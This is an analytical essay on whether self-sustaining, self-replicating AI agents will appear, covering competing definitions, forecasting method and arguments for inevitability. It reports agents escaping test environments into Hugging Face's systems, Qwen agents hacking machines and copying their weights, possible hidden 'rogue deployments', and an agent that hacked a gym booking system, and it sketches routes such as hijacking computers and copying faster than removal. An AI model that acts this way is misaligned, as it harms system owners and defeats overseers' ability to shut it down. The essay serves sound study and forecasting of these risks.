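# Forecasting self-sustaining AI agents: possible, likely or inevitable?

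## What a self-sustaining AI agent would be

A self-sustaining AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act in the world and gets enough money or computing power to keep running without a human sponsor. It might sell work online and pay its own bills, or break into other people's machines and run there for free. The idea combines a decades-old problem in computer security, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, with a question from AI safety research about what would happen if nobody could switch a capable system off. Several groups have built or tested parts of such an agent, and some writers think its arrival is certain. They do not all define it the same way, and whether a forecast holds can depend on the definition.

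### Models, agents and the cost of running one

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its replies. Anyone who has the file of weights and machines big enough to load it can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as with the Chinese model family Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models, GPT and Claude, on machines they control and sell access through an interface called an API. The customer's software sends text over the internet, the company runs the model, and the customer pays for the amount of text that goes in and out.

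A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone adds a scaffold, which is the software, instructions and memory files that turn text into action. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes some reasoning and then a next action. The scaffold carries out that action, perhaps by running code, opening a web page or handing part of the job to a second agent. It then adds the outcome to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Unlike a chatbot, an agent keeps working when its user is away. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at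 Cornell, gives the examples of a user taking a shower or going to sleep.

Every turn of that loop costs money because a language model needs a good deal of computation for each step, whereas running ordinary software one more time costs almost nothing. *On the Loose*, a 2026 Hyperdimensional essay on agents beyond human control, treats this cost as the only limit on copying that comes from the technology itself. The cost can be low. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of about one dollar an hour for running MiniMax-M2.5, a model suited to agents, or about $720 for a month of continuous work. Server rental, paid tools, payment fees and failed attempts add to this.

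Normally a person or a company pays for all of this, and the agent stops when they stop paying. Without them, the most straightforward option, according to *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, is for the agent to pay for API access with money it has made. It could also steal computing power. An agent that ran on hijacked computers would count as self-sustaining even if it never earned any money, because the owners would be paying for the electricity without having agreed to support it.

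### METR's definition of 2023

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an influential early definition. Kinniment and colleagues call the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", and a system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
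- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt a different one.

This definition describes what a system could do, so a model that has never left the laboratory, or tried to, might fully meet it.

The threshold also does not require the system to be able to escape from its developer or steal its own weights. Kinniment and colleagues left this out so that the threshold would still be informative after a leak or a theft. If the weights are already in circulation, the agent has nothing to escape from, and whoever holds them can also train the model further towards harmful uses. The same reasoning covers models whose developers publish the weights. A forecast that looks only for a breakout from a company's servers may therefore miss agents that start from leaked, stolen or published weights.

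The team also tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, on twelve tasks that it considered less demanding than the full ability. The agents completed only the easiest of them. Those scores are now out of date, but the definition is still useful.

### The self-sovereign agent and its four levels

Three years later Qu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, including the AI security researcher Dawn Song, proposed a definition built around money. Their "self-sovereign agent" has four properties. Operational independence means it works without a person watching in real time. Resource autonomy means it can acquire and spend enough resources to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or restart itself on different infrastructure, so no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour,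 strategies or tools as conditions change.

Much of this overlaps with METR's list, but there are two differences. Qu and colleagues include persistence, which sets a condition on how the rest of the world can respond, and METR's definition has no equivalent. METR's threshold also requires an agent to install its own weights, whereas Qu and colleagues allow it to pay for a model that somebody else runs.

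The paper arranges the properties as a ladder. The examples below use an imaginary poster-selling agent, which extends the paper's sketch of an agent that receives $5 for a job such as a poster design and spends $0.75 on running costs.

1. A tool-assisted agent acts over many steps, but a person supplies the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment. Stopping the process or cancelling its passwords ends it. One example is the agent that an Australian man reportedly used to get into a fully booked Pilates class. It hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation, Anadolu reported, and it was still a tool working for its user.

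2. An economically self-sustained agent controls its own funds and meets the break-even condition: its expected income at least equals the full cost of running, failures included. The poster seller reaches this level when its sales cover its bills. It still depends on one host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, and closing that account stops the agent however much money it has.

3. A persistent agent treats any one machine as disposable. The poster seller rents a server from a second company, transfers its keys, instructions and memory, and starts a copy there. If the first company shuts it down, the copy carries on. The line of copies lasts as long as new ones start faster than anyone removes them.

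4. A fully self-sovereign agent also revises its own methods and code, tests the changes and reverses the ones that fail. When the marketplace bans automated sellers, the poster agent rebuilds its tools and goes into another line of work.

Agents at the second level and above meet the opening definition of self-sustaining, even if they never copy themselves. This matters for forecasting because a program that covers its costs on one rented server is a much smaller event than a population of programs that nobody can remove, yet the same headline could describe either.

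Existing systems have some of these features. Qu and colleagues point to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and to Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. They add that most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a joke cryptocurrency, and that a change in one platform's rules could shut them down.

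Conway Research makes the bolder claim that its open-source project Automaton is the first AI that can earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. COAI Research's *Position* quotes this claim and the project's tagline, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". Without evidence such as financial accounts, the claim is not enough to place Automaton on the second level, let alone the fourth.

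### Copying the scaffold and copying the weights

"Replication" covers two operations, one much harder than the other. A scaffold replicator copies only its instructions and memory, and rents or steals access to a model that someone else runs. The files that distinguish one such agent from another can be as small as 50 kilobytes of text, and the surrounding software is often free to download. A weight replicator also copies the model and runs it on machines it has obtained. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, estimated the transfer at around 100 gigabytes for each newly hacked machine, which is about two million times the size of those text files. O'Reilly thought a company's network monitoring would almost certainly catch it.

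Scaffold replication is the lighter method, but it leaves the agent more dependent on others. A scaffold replicator needs a model provider, which can close its account, although the agent may be able to switch to another. A weight replicator doesn't need a provider, but it has to find hardware powerful enough to run the model and either pay for it or steal it.

A test by Palisade Research, a security laboratory, shows that an AI agent needs access to its own weights to copy itself. Agents based on Qwen broke into computers in a test environment, copied their own weights across and started a working replica. Agents based on Claude and GPT lack that access, so the researchers had them install Qwen on the target machine instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* explains. This is good evidence that they can install models, but it is only a stand-in for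 self-copying because the installed model was not the one that did the hacking.

Going rogue usually means acting against the wishes of the people in charge, which is different from either kind of copying. In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hyperdimensional calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout and somebody could, as a last resort, have found the machines and shut them down. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed escapes during cybersecurity evaluations that summer. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue, for example if it supported itself through honest freelance work and never harmed anyone.

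Some cases are borderline. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at four AI companies. It concludes that agents working there could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment" and had a reason to do so. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that operate on their own without any person knowing about them. If they ran on the company's own machines, the company would be unknowingly paying for them. A careful forecast would have to define in advance whether that makes the company a victim or a sponsor.

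The definitions also differ on motive. Ben Hayum of CNAS uses "sovereign agents" for agents that pursue their own survival. He calls the ones that escaped that summer "persistent agents", though "persistent" has a different meaning at the third level of the ladder. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian report on Hayum's study, lists three ways an agent might become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent could conclude that surviving is the best way to do its job. Qu and colleagues do not require a survival motive. They consider agents that keep to a goal set by their developer, such as steady revenue, and they assume no self-awareness. Their version is easier to check from outside, because records show income and running costs but often not motives.

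### Self-sufficient AI

All the agents described so far depend on the human economy. People buy the posters, run the data centres and repair the power lines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a far more demanding condition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, would meet it if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain power stations and buildings, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them.

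Ability alone would not make AI systems self-sustaining. If people still did the physical work at power plants, AI systems able to do it might not have the robots in place when they needed them. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in a given sector without people, and observes that no major sector of the economy has reached it yet. For example, farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but without people to operate it the harvest would be zero.

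In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss one weaker version of the condition, in which people do only physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI directs them. Cotra suggests that a thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine jams at a mine in Chile. Their predicted dates also differ by decades, but neither view has much bearing on whether an agent could rent a server next year.

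The table applies the definitions to five systems. Only the first is real.

| System | Self-sustaining agent? | Autonomous replication and adaptation? | Self-sovereign level | Self-sufficient AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen agent copying itself in Palisade's test | No: researchers supplied the machines | Not shown: it earned nothing | 1 | No |
| Poster seller on one server, unable to copy itself | Yes | No | 2 | No |
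| Poster seller that adapts and copies its scaffold, using a rented model | Yes | No: it cannot install its own weights | 4 | No |
| The same agent, running and copying its own weights | Yes | Yes | 4 | No |
| Fully automated chip, power and robot industry that a company funds | No: it has a sponsor | Probably | 1, while the company controls the funds | Yes |

The poster seller with a rented model is hard to classify because it ranks at the top of one scale and fails the other. It may well be the easiest hard-to-remove agent to build, since it never has to move a large file.

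In late 2026 agents can do much of this, but only in parts. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic found models with 30 billion weights or fewer could perform many of the separate tasks of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Hyperdimensional calls the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable, while Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told reporters that the likelihood of models spreading autonomously is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Where the evidence falls between these two positions is an open question, and the answer may depend on the kind of agent.

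## Stating the forecast so that it can prove true or false

Without dates, it is hard to tell whether Hyperdimensional's "inevitable" conflicts with Jessica Ji's "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Somebody who puts the chance at 10% by 2030 and at nearly 100% by 2100 could say both. The two statements also concern different events, since Hyperdimensional is forecasting the arrival of agents and Ji the spread of models. Neither statement is easy to prove wrong. If no such agent has appeared by 2040, one could still appear later, and "not zero" fits any outcome. A forecast that can prove false needs an event that an outsider would recognise, a date and a probability.

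### Six claims behind "it could happen"

The sentence "a self-sustaining agent could appear" can stand for any of these:

- It is logically possible: the description contains no contradiction. A program that guesses every password on its first attempt also passes.
- It is physically possible: no law of nature rules it out.
- It is buildable with present tools: a competent team could put one together now from existing models and software.
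- It is worth someone's while: a person, a company or an agent would gain enough to make the attempt and keep trying after failures.
- It is likely by a date: the chance is above one half by, say, the end of 2028.
- It is certain in the end: the chance approaches 100% for anyone who waits long enough.

Hardly anyone disputes that self-sustaining AI agents are logically and physically possible. Laboratory tests can show that such an agent could be built, but not that anyone will build one. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting, illustrates this difference with the video game Angry Birds. Forecasters trying to predict when an AI would first play it at a superhuman level noticed that the yearly contest attracted little interest and that scores had declined in some years. The date depended almost entirely on whether someone with money and skill would work on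 the problem, rather than on the game's difficulty.

Some forecasts deliberately cover only capability. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had three forecasters and an estimate of May 2026. A model might be capable in that sense even if no copy has ever run outside a test.

### How people read "possible" and "likely"

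In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, what odds that meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the same phrase, but their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

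Kent's remedy was a table of five bands, from "almost certainly not" at about 7% to "almost certain" at about 93%, with "probable" at 75%, give or take 12 points. "Possible" had no band, because Kent wanted to reserve it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Kent also wanted to ban all modifiers of it, such as "serious" and "distinct". It is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, however weak. Some colleagues objected that the table gave language false precision, and Kent eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

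Surveys suggest that Kent was right about the problem. A CIA survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%, the same range as on Kent's board. Even "likely" may convey a lower probability than many writers intend. Britons rated it 6.65 out of 10 on average in YouGov's *How likely is likely?*, near the bottom of Kent's band for "probable".

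The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran a much larger quiz, with over 5,000 participants according to Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. Participants gave phrases a number from 0 to 100 and also compared them in pairs. When they had to choose whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly, Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

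Listeners tend to take "can" to mean that a result is more likely than the speaker intended. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people ranges, such as laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences about them. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the extreme and therefore unlikely result, but a further experiment found that listeners took it to imply a probable one. A researcher may therefore write "AI agents can copy themselves" to describe the best run in a laboratory, and the public may read it as a description of what agents normally do.

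Readers interpret probability phrases more accurately when the numbers appear right beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would have an overlap of 53%. Average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets after the phrase. A pop-up note or a link to a table of definitions helped little.

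A number can suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has. Kent dropped his first table, which had eleven grades, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. But a forecaster can give a range, such as 10–30% by the end of 2028. Readers can then see how unsure the forecaster is, which they can't tell from "a real possibility".

### One agent or many

A forecaster can claim that at least one self-sustaining agent will appear (an existence claim) or that such agents will become numerous or lasting (a prevalence claim). Suppose people start 10,000 agents and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of supporting itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, but the expected number of successes is only one. More attempts always make the existence claim more likely to be true, because one success is enough. Prevalence depends on how a typical agent fares, including how fast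 others remove it.

A technology can exist for years without becoming widespread. In the discussion between Cotra and Lee, Lee recalls visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see sidewalk delivery robots from the company Starship. The robots worked and looked useful, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee was not sure exactly why, but suspected a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin margins. A 2020 forecast that "delivery robots will happen" would have been right as a claim about existence but, so far, wrong as a claim about prevalence.

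### Hazard rates and "when, not if"

Kent describes a briefing officer who has photographs of a foreign airfield and says that the owners could easily lengthen the runway and "sooner or later they probably will". Kent classes this as an estimate made almost without evidence. "When, not if" is a stronger version of the same claim, and expressing it as a hazard rate makes its assumptions explicit.

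A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If the hazard is 5% every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.95. The chance of getting through ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance that the event has happened. In general, with hazards h₁, h₂ and so on up to year n:

chance by year n = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

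Now let the hazard start at the same 5% but fall by a fifth each year, to 4%, 3.2%, 2.56% and so on.

| Years from now | Hazard stays at 5% | Hazard falls by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| No time limit | 100% | 22% |

The two columns give the same forecast for next year, but only the left-hand one makes the event inevitable. In the right-hand column, the yearly hazards never add up to more than 25%, and the total chance can't exceed that sum. Saying "when, not if" therefore assumes that the hazard doesn't fade, or fades slowly enough for the sum to grow without limit. If it does fade slowly, knowing that the event is inevitable is little help to a planner. For example, if each year's hazard is 5% divided by the number of the year, the event is certain to happen eventually, but it takes more than 500,000 years to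 reach an even chance.

The hazard for self-sustaining agents could rise if models get cheaper, or fall if identity checks on accounts and payments get stricter.

The same arithmetic lets us compare conflicting forecasts that cover different periods. Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI, a far harder condition to meet, at over 50% within 10 years, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of at least 6.7% a year. Lee gives it less than 10% within 20 years, or at most about 0.5% a year, with a median of 50 years. For both of Lee's figures to hold, the hazard has to rise to about 2% a year after the first two decades. Lee also allows a 10–20% chance that it never happens, so the cumulative probability levels off at 80–90%, which makes self-sufficient AI likely but not inevitable in Lee's view.

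One outcome does not show whether a probability was right. Many people decided that the 2016 US election had refuted FiveThirtyEight's model, although, as YouGov points out, the model had given Trump a slightly better chance of winning than a coin has of landing heads twice in a row. A forecast has to be about an event that either happens or doesn't. Judging the forecaster's probabilities takes a record of many such forecasts, which dated questions supply.

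### How a loose question goes wrong

Forecasting sites settle, or "resolve", each question by its written rules. Manifold is a prediction market, a site where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Its question *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* was about whether models would be able to "replicate and survive in the wild", a possibility taken from an interview with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The question would resolve Yes if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had met this condition. An exaggerated company announcement could therefore have produced a Yes even if no such agent existed, while a real agent would not have counted unless one of them announced it. One user commented that the rule about Amodei was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

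In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil calls such questions misaligned, because their literal rules don't match what the asker wanted to know. A question can also resolve No even though the event happened. One market, on whether North Korea would launch a missile, accepted only the US Department of Defense as a source. The launch took place, but the department declined to confirm it, so the market resolved No.

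Questions about income are especially sensitive to wording. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* allowed the AI at most $100 to start with and stood at 11%. Terminator2, an AI agent that bets on Manifold, asked whether any agent would make a return above 10% on a prediction-market portfolio by the end of 2026, and that question stood at 88%. The deadlines differ, but a journalist could describe either event as "an AI makes money by itself". A 10% return on $100 is $10, which would not pay for half a day of the model whose reported running cost is a dollar an hour. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. A loosely worded question might count that as an AI supporting itself, even though the system belongs to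 a company with people running it.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant who could see the whole future could say definitively if the event happened, a test they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that fails. "Will AI agents become self-sustaining?" also fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask for how long, with whose money and whether theft counts. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones.

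### Three questions that someone could settle

These three cover a single agent, a population and a self-sufficient system.

| | One agent | A population | A self-sufficient system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent starts with at most $100 and pays its full running costs for 90 days in a row from sales to willing customers, without betting or trading | At least 50 devices, 10 or more of them with outside owners, run copies of an agent when a public removal attempt begins, and at least 50 run its descendants 365 days later | AI systems, with their power plants, mines, chip factories and robots, maintain themselves and grow for a year without human work |
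| Deadline | The 90 days end by December 31, 2028 | The 365 days end by December 31, 2030 | The year ends by March 31, 2036 |
| Proof required | An independent auditor checks the income, bills and activity logs | Two unconnected security organisations trace the later copies to the earlier ones | Independent engineers inspect the whole supply chain and find no step that needs a person |
| Hidden human help | The agent may hire people at market rates. Gifts, free credits, unpaid repairs and purchases by the developer's associates rule it out | A person may release the agent. Any later payment, restart or instruction from that person rules it out | People steering robots remotely count as human work, and so do spare parts that people made |
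| Undetected cases | No, unless an audit appears by June 30, 2029 | Copies that searchers missed count if evidence of continuous activity appears by June 30, 2031. A population that nobody noticed does not count | No, unless the inspection is complete by December 31, 2036 |

The rules for one agent mostly follow Manifold's $10,000 question. Its author excluded gambling because somebody could set 100 agents to bet on sports and point to the one that got lucky, and excluded theft because earning requires a willing payer. Excluding theft makes the question narrower than the definition of a self-sustaining agent, which also covers one that runs on hijacked computers. At a dollar an hour, the agent would have to earn at least $2,160 over the 90 days, plus enough to cover server rental and fees. The audit narrows the question further, so a forecaster who thinks the event has a 30% chance, and that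 a successful agent would have a 50% chance of passing an audit in time, should answer 15%.

The population thresholds of 50 devices in all, and 10 that belong to somebody other than the main owner, come from a question about self-replication before 2030 that Manifold shares with Metaculus. Its rules allow a deliberate release but exclude any agent that needs a further human signal to keep copying itself, and at least one copy must itself have made copies. The forecast adds a removal attempt, because an agent that nobody has tried to remove has not been shown to survive removal. The allowance for missed copies is a stricter form of a rule in Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which accepted overwhelming evidence in place of direct observation. The requirement for two organisations comes from a case in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, in which a market on whether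 Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on one institute's maps. Hours before the deadline, an unapproved edit showed the town as captured, and the market paid out on an advance that had not happened.

Self-sufficiency is the hardest to settle because nobody can run Cotra's own test, which is whether the machines would carry on if every human died. A year without human work is a demanding substitute. As Planned Obsolescence explains, Cotra expects an ambiguous period when people still do odd jobs across the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Under the rules above, the answer is No throughout that period, even if the machines could have managed alone. Someone who shares Cotra's view that self-sufficiency is more likely than not by early 2036 should therefore give this question a lower probability than self-sufficiency itself. Forecasters who play for points or money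 also have a reason to understate the probability, because they could not collect a reward if such a system had killed everyone.

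## Testing arguments that it must happen

An essay on the web forum LessWrong presents the arrival of self-sustaining agents as a chain of events. Models keep getting smarter and cheaper, so somebody will eventually release an agent that makes money when told to. Once its income exceeds its costs, it can keep itself running and then start copies, which will evolve. The author concludes that crossing the threshold "isn't a question of if, it's a question of when".

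Other writers reach similar conclusions from the history of invention, economic competition, or the number of people likely to try. Most of these arguments support some weaker claim, but usually not that the outcome is certain.

### Earn, survive, replicate, evolve

The essay describes an imaginary agent that does freelance programming, saves its profits and starts copies of itself. Each step depends on a condition that is easy to miss because the essay introduces it with the word "once".

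1. An agent earns more than it spends. The author expects this because models are improving and their costs are falling. But cheaper models also push down the price of the work. If clients can get a web page from their own AI subscription for a dollar, they have little reason to pay a stranger's agent $40.

2. Once it earns more than it spends, it can survive. This is true for as long as the income lasts and nobody closes the account or server that the agent relies on.

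3. Once it can survive, it can replicate. A surplus pays for a second copy, but the agent also needs a reason to start one. In the story its creator supplies the reason, with an instruction to launch a copy whenever the balance passes $150. Without that instruction, a profitable agent might just send its earnings to its owner.

4. Once it replicates, it will evolve. For this, copies have to differ from their parents, and useful differences have to build up faster than harmful ones. The author imagines agents writing down lessons for their successors, such as keeping a log of failed bug fixes. Qu and colleagues warn that simple self-improvement methods may overfit to short-term signals or spoil behaviour that used to work.

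The conclusion needs "will" at every step, and at two of them the author argues only for "can".

After six months in the story, the agent's descendants number in the thousands, too many bid for too few freelance jobs, and some family lines die out. This is a problem for the story's own argument, because one agent's profit doesn't guarantee a profit for its copies. A population would stop growing at whatever size the market could support. Some descendants escape this limit by starting software businesses, and others by defrauding clients. Both are possible, but the argument has to assume them separately.

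The author says the essay is mostly meant to convey a "vibe", that its stories are parables rather than predictions, and that the details and timing may be wrong. The author also thought that agents could not yet survive alone, because they got stuck in loops and needed people to get them out. That assessment is quickly becoming outdated. Qu and colleagues cite a project in which Claude agents, with little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The author stands by the essay's "core logic", which holds up as an account of how self-sustaining agents could arise and spread but doesn't establish that they will.

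### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that even if nobody funds a particular technology, general progress in tools and understanding may one day make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds.

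This fits self-sustaining agents fairly well. Companies are improving models, automated payments and rentable servers for ordinary commercial reasons, and every improvement leaves less work for a hobbyist who wants to combine them into one.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture isn't true by definition. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or if people could develop some capability but never did, even though research continued. Somebody who accepts the conjecture can still think that development will stop before it is complete. For self-sustaining agents, permanent technical difficulty seems the least plausible of these three obstacles, because so many of the parts already exist.

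Even if the conjecture is true, it can't be used to predict dates. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to predicting where a traveller will be, which is hard after one hour but easier after five, when the traveller will predictably have arrived. Forecasting whether self-sustaining agents will exist by 2028 is like guessing the traveller's position within the first hour.

The conjecture also covers only capabilities. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture could still be true if thousands of people were able to release a self-sustaining agent and nobody had.

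### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by only a few hours in 1876, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), so the world would have had a telephone without Bell. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" One could make the same argument about self-sustaining AI agents, with a capable model, a cryptocurrency wallet and a rented server as the preconditions.

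Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton noticed that people had also arrived at the idea of multiple discovery independently, many times since at least the early 19th century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he stated the claim more carefully, writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are focusing on the problem.

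A list like this leaves out any invention that everyone missed, even if the conditions for it were right. Kevin Kelly, who believes that technology is broadly inevitable, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history more than once.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for rates of independent discovery instead of examples. A 1966 survey of academics implied that rivals reached the result first on about 2.5% of research projects. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein model they complete, 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02%, even counting every formal dispute over who invented something first as independent discovery.

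Clancy then asks how long the world would wait if the first discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. But important ideas attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody will have published the idea after 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of backup discoverers, provided that people can see their importance in advance.

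Self-sustaining agents meet that condition. Researchers have published definitions of them, Conway Research already advertises one, and forecasters bet on related events. One developer's decision to hold back would therefore make little difference, and the evidence on simultaneous invention is best used to support this point.

Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that anyone will succeed. Merton's second condition is attention, and attention often follows rewards. The legal scholar Mark Lemley suggests in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that patents may speed up invention by making inventors afraid of losing a race, although the historical support is "far from uniform". Bell and Gray were competing for a valuable patent, but an agent that keeps its own income offers its inventor no comparable prize. One working telephone was also enough to show that telephones were possible, whereas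 a self-sustaining agent has to keep earning enough to pay its bills.

### Competition and technological determinism

Technological determinists think that technology itself strongly influences society and what people invent next. Their critics, the social constructivists, emphasise people's choices. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Allan Dafoe, who wrote a thesis on the subject and then led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a position between the two.

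Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt useful technologies. He is responding to a well-known objection to determinism, that technology only gives people options. If one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Technologies can spread this way without making life better. Dafoe's example is agriculture, which probably lowered the typical person's health and welfare for a long time.

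Constructivists reply that a close look at any invention shows people with competing ideas and plenty of dead ends. Nothing guaranteed that the bicycle would look as it does. Dafoe thinks that constructivist methods suit such details but can't explain large patterns like Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Each view may be right at its own scale. For example, companies could find it almost impossible to avoid AI agents altogether, but they could still be free to choose who controls an agent's money.

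Competition rewards whoever gets the advantage. A firm whose agent works day and night gains on its rivals only if the firm receives the proceeds. If it sets the agent free with all its income, it has given away an asset. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect money-making agents to spread, but a weak reason to expect agents without sponsors to spread.

A few self-sustaining agents might arise by accident. For example, a company could collapse and leave behind an agent that was already paying its own server bills. Competition among agents could also favour those that keep their earnings and copy themselves, as in the LessWrong essay, but only after some agents were supporting themselves, so it can't explain where the first ones would come from.

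### Many independent attempts

The argument from numbers relies only on probability, not on a theory of technology. If each attempt to create a self-sustaining agent has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% in 10,000.

This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, many agents would use the same few models, look for work on the same websites and run into the same identity checks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one shared obstacle blocks every attempt, and that otherwise each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then half of 63%, or about 32%.

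| Attempts | All independent | Even chance that one obstacle blocks them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 50% |

More attempts can make up for bad luck but not for an obstacle that stops every attempt, so the right-hand column never gets above 50%.

If the 0.1% is instead an average that already allows for the obstacle, the rate without the obstacle must be 0.2%. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 43%, which is higher than 32% but still well below 63%.

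An obstacle might affect only one kind of agent. Identity checks on freelance websites, for example, would not stop an agent that runs on hijacked computers, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of success by each route before combining the estimates. Obstacles that agents share make a first success less likely, but they also make it more likely that others will soon follow, because such an obstacle can disappear for all of them at once. If a payment company dropped its checks, or a new model removed a common weakness, several agents might succeed within weeks of one another.

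### What answering the objections proves

Qu and colleagues take on four objections to the idea that self-sovereign agents are inevitable or important.

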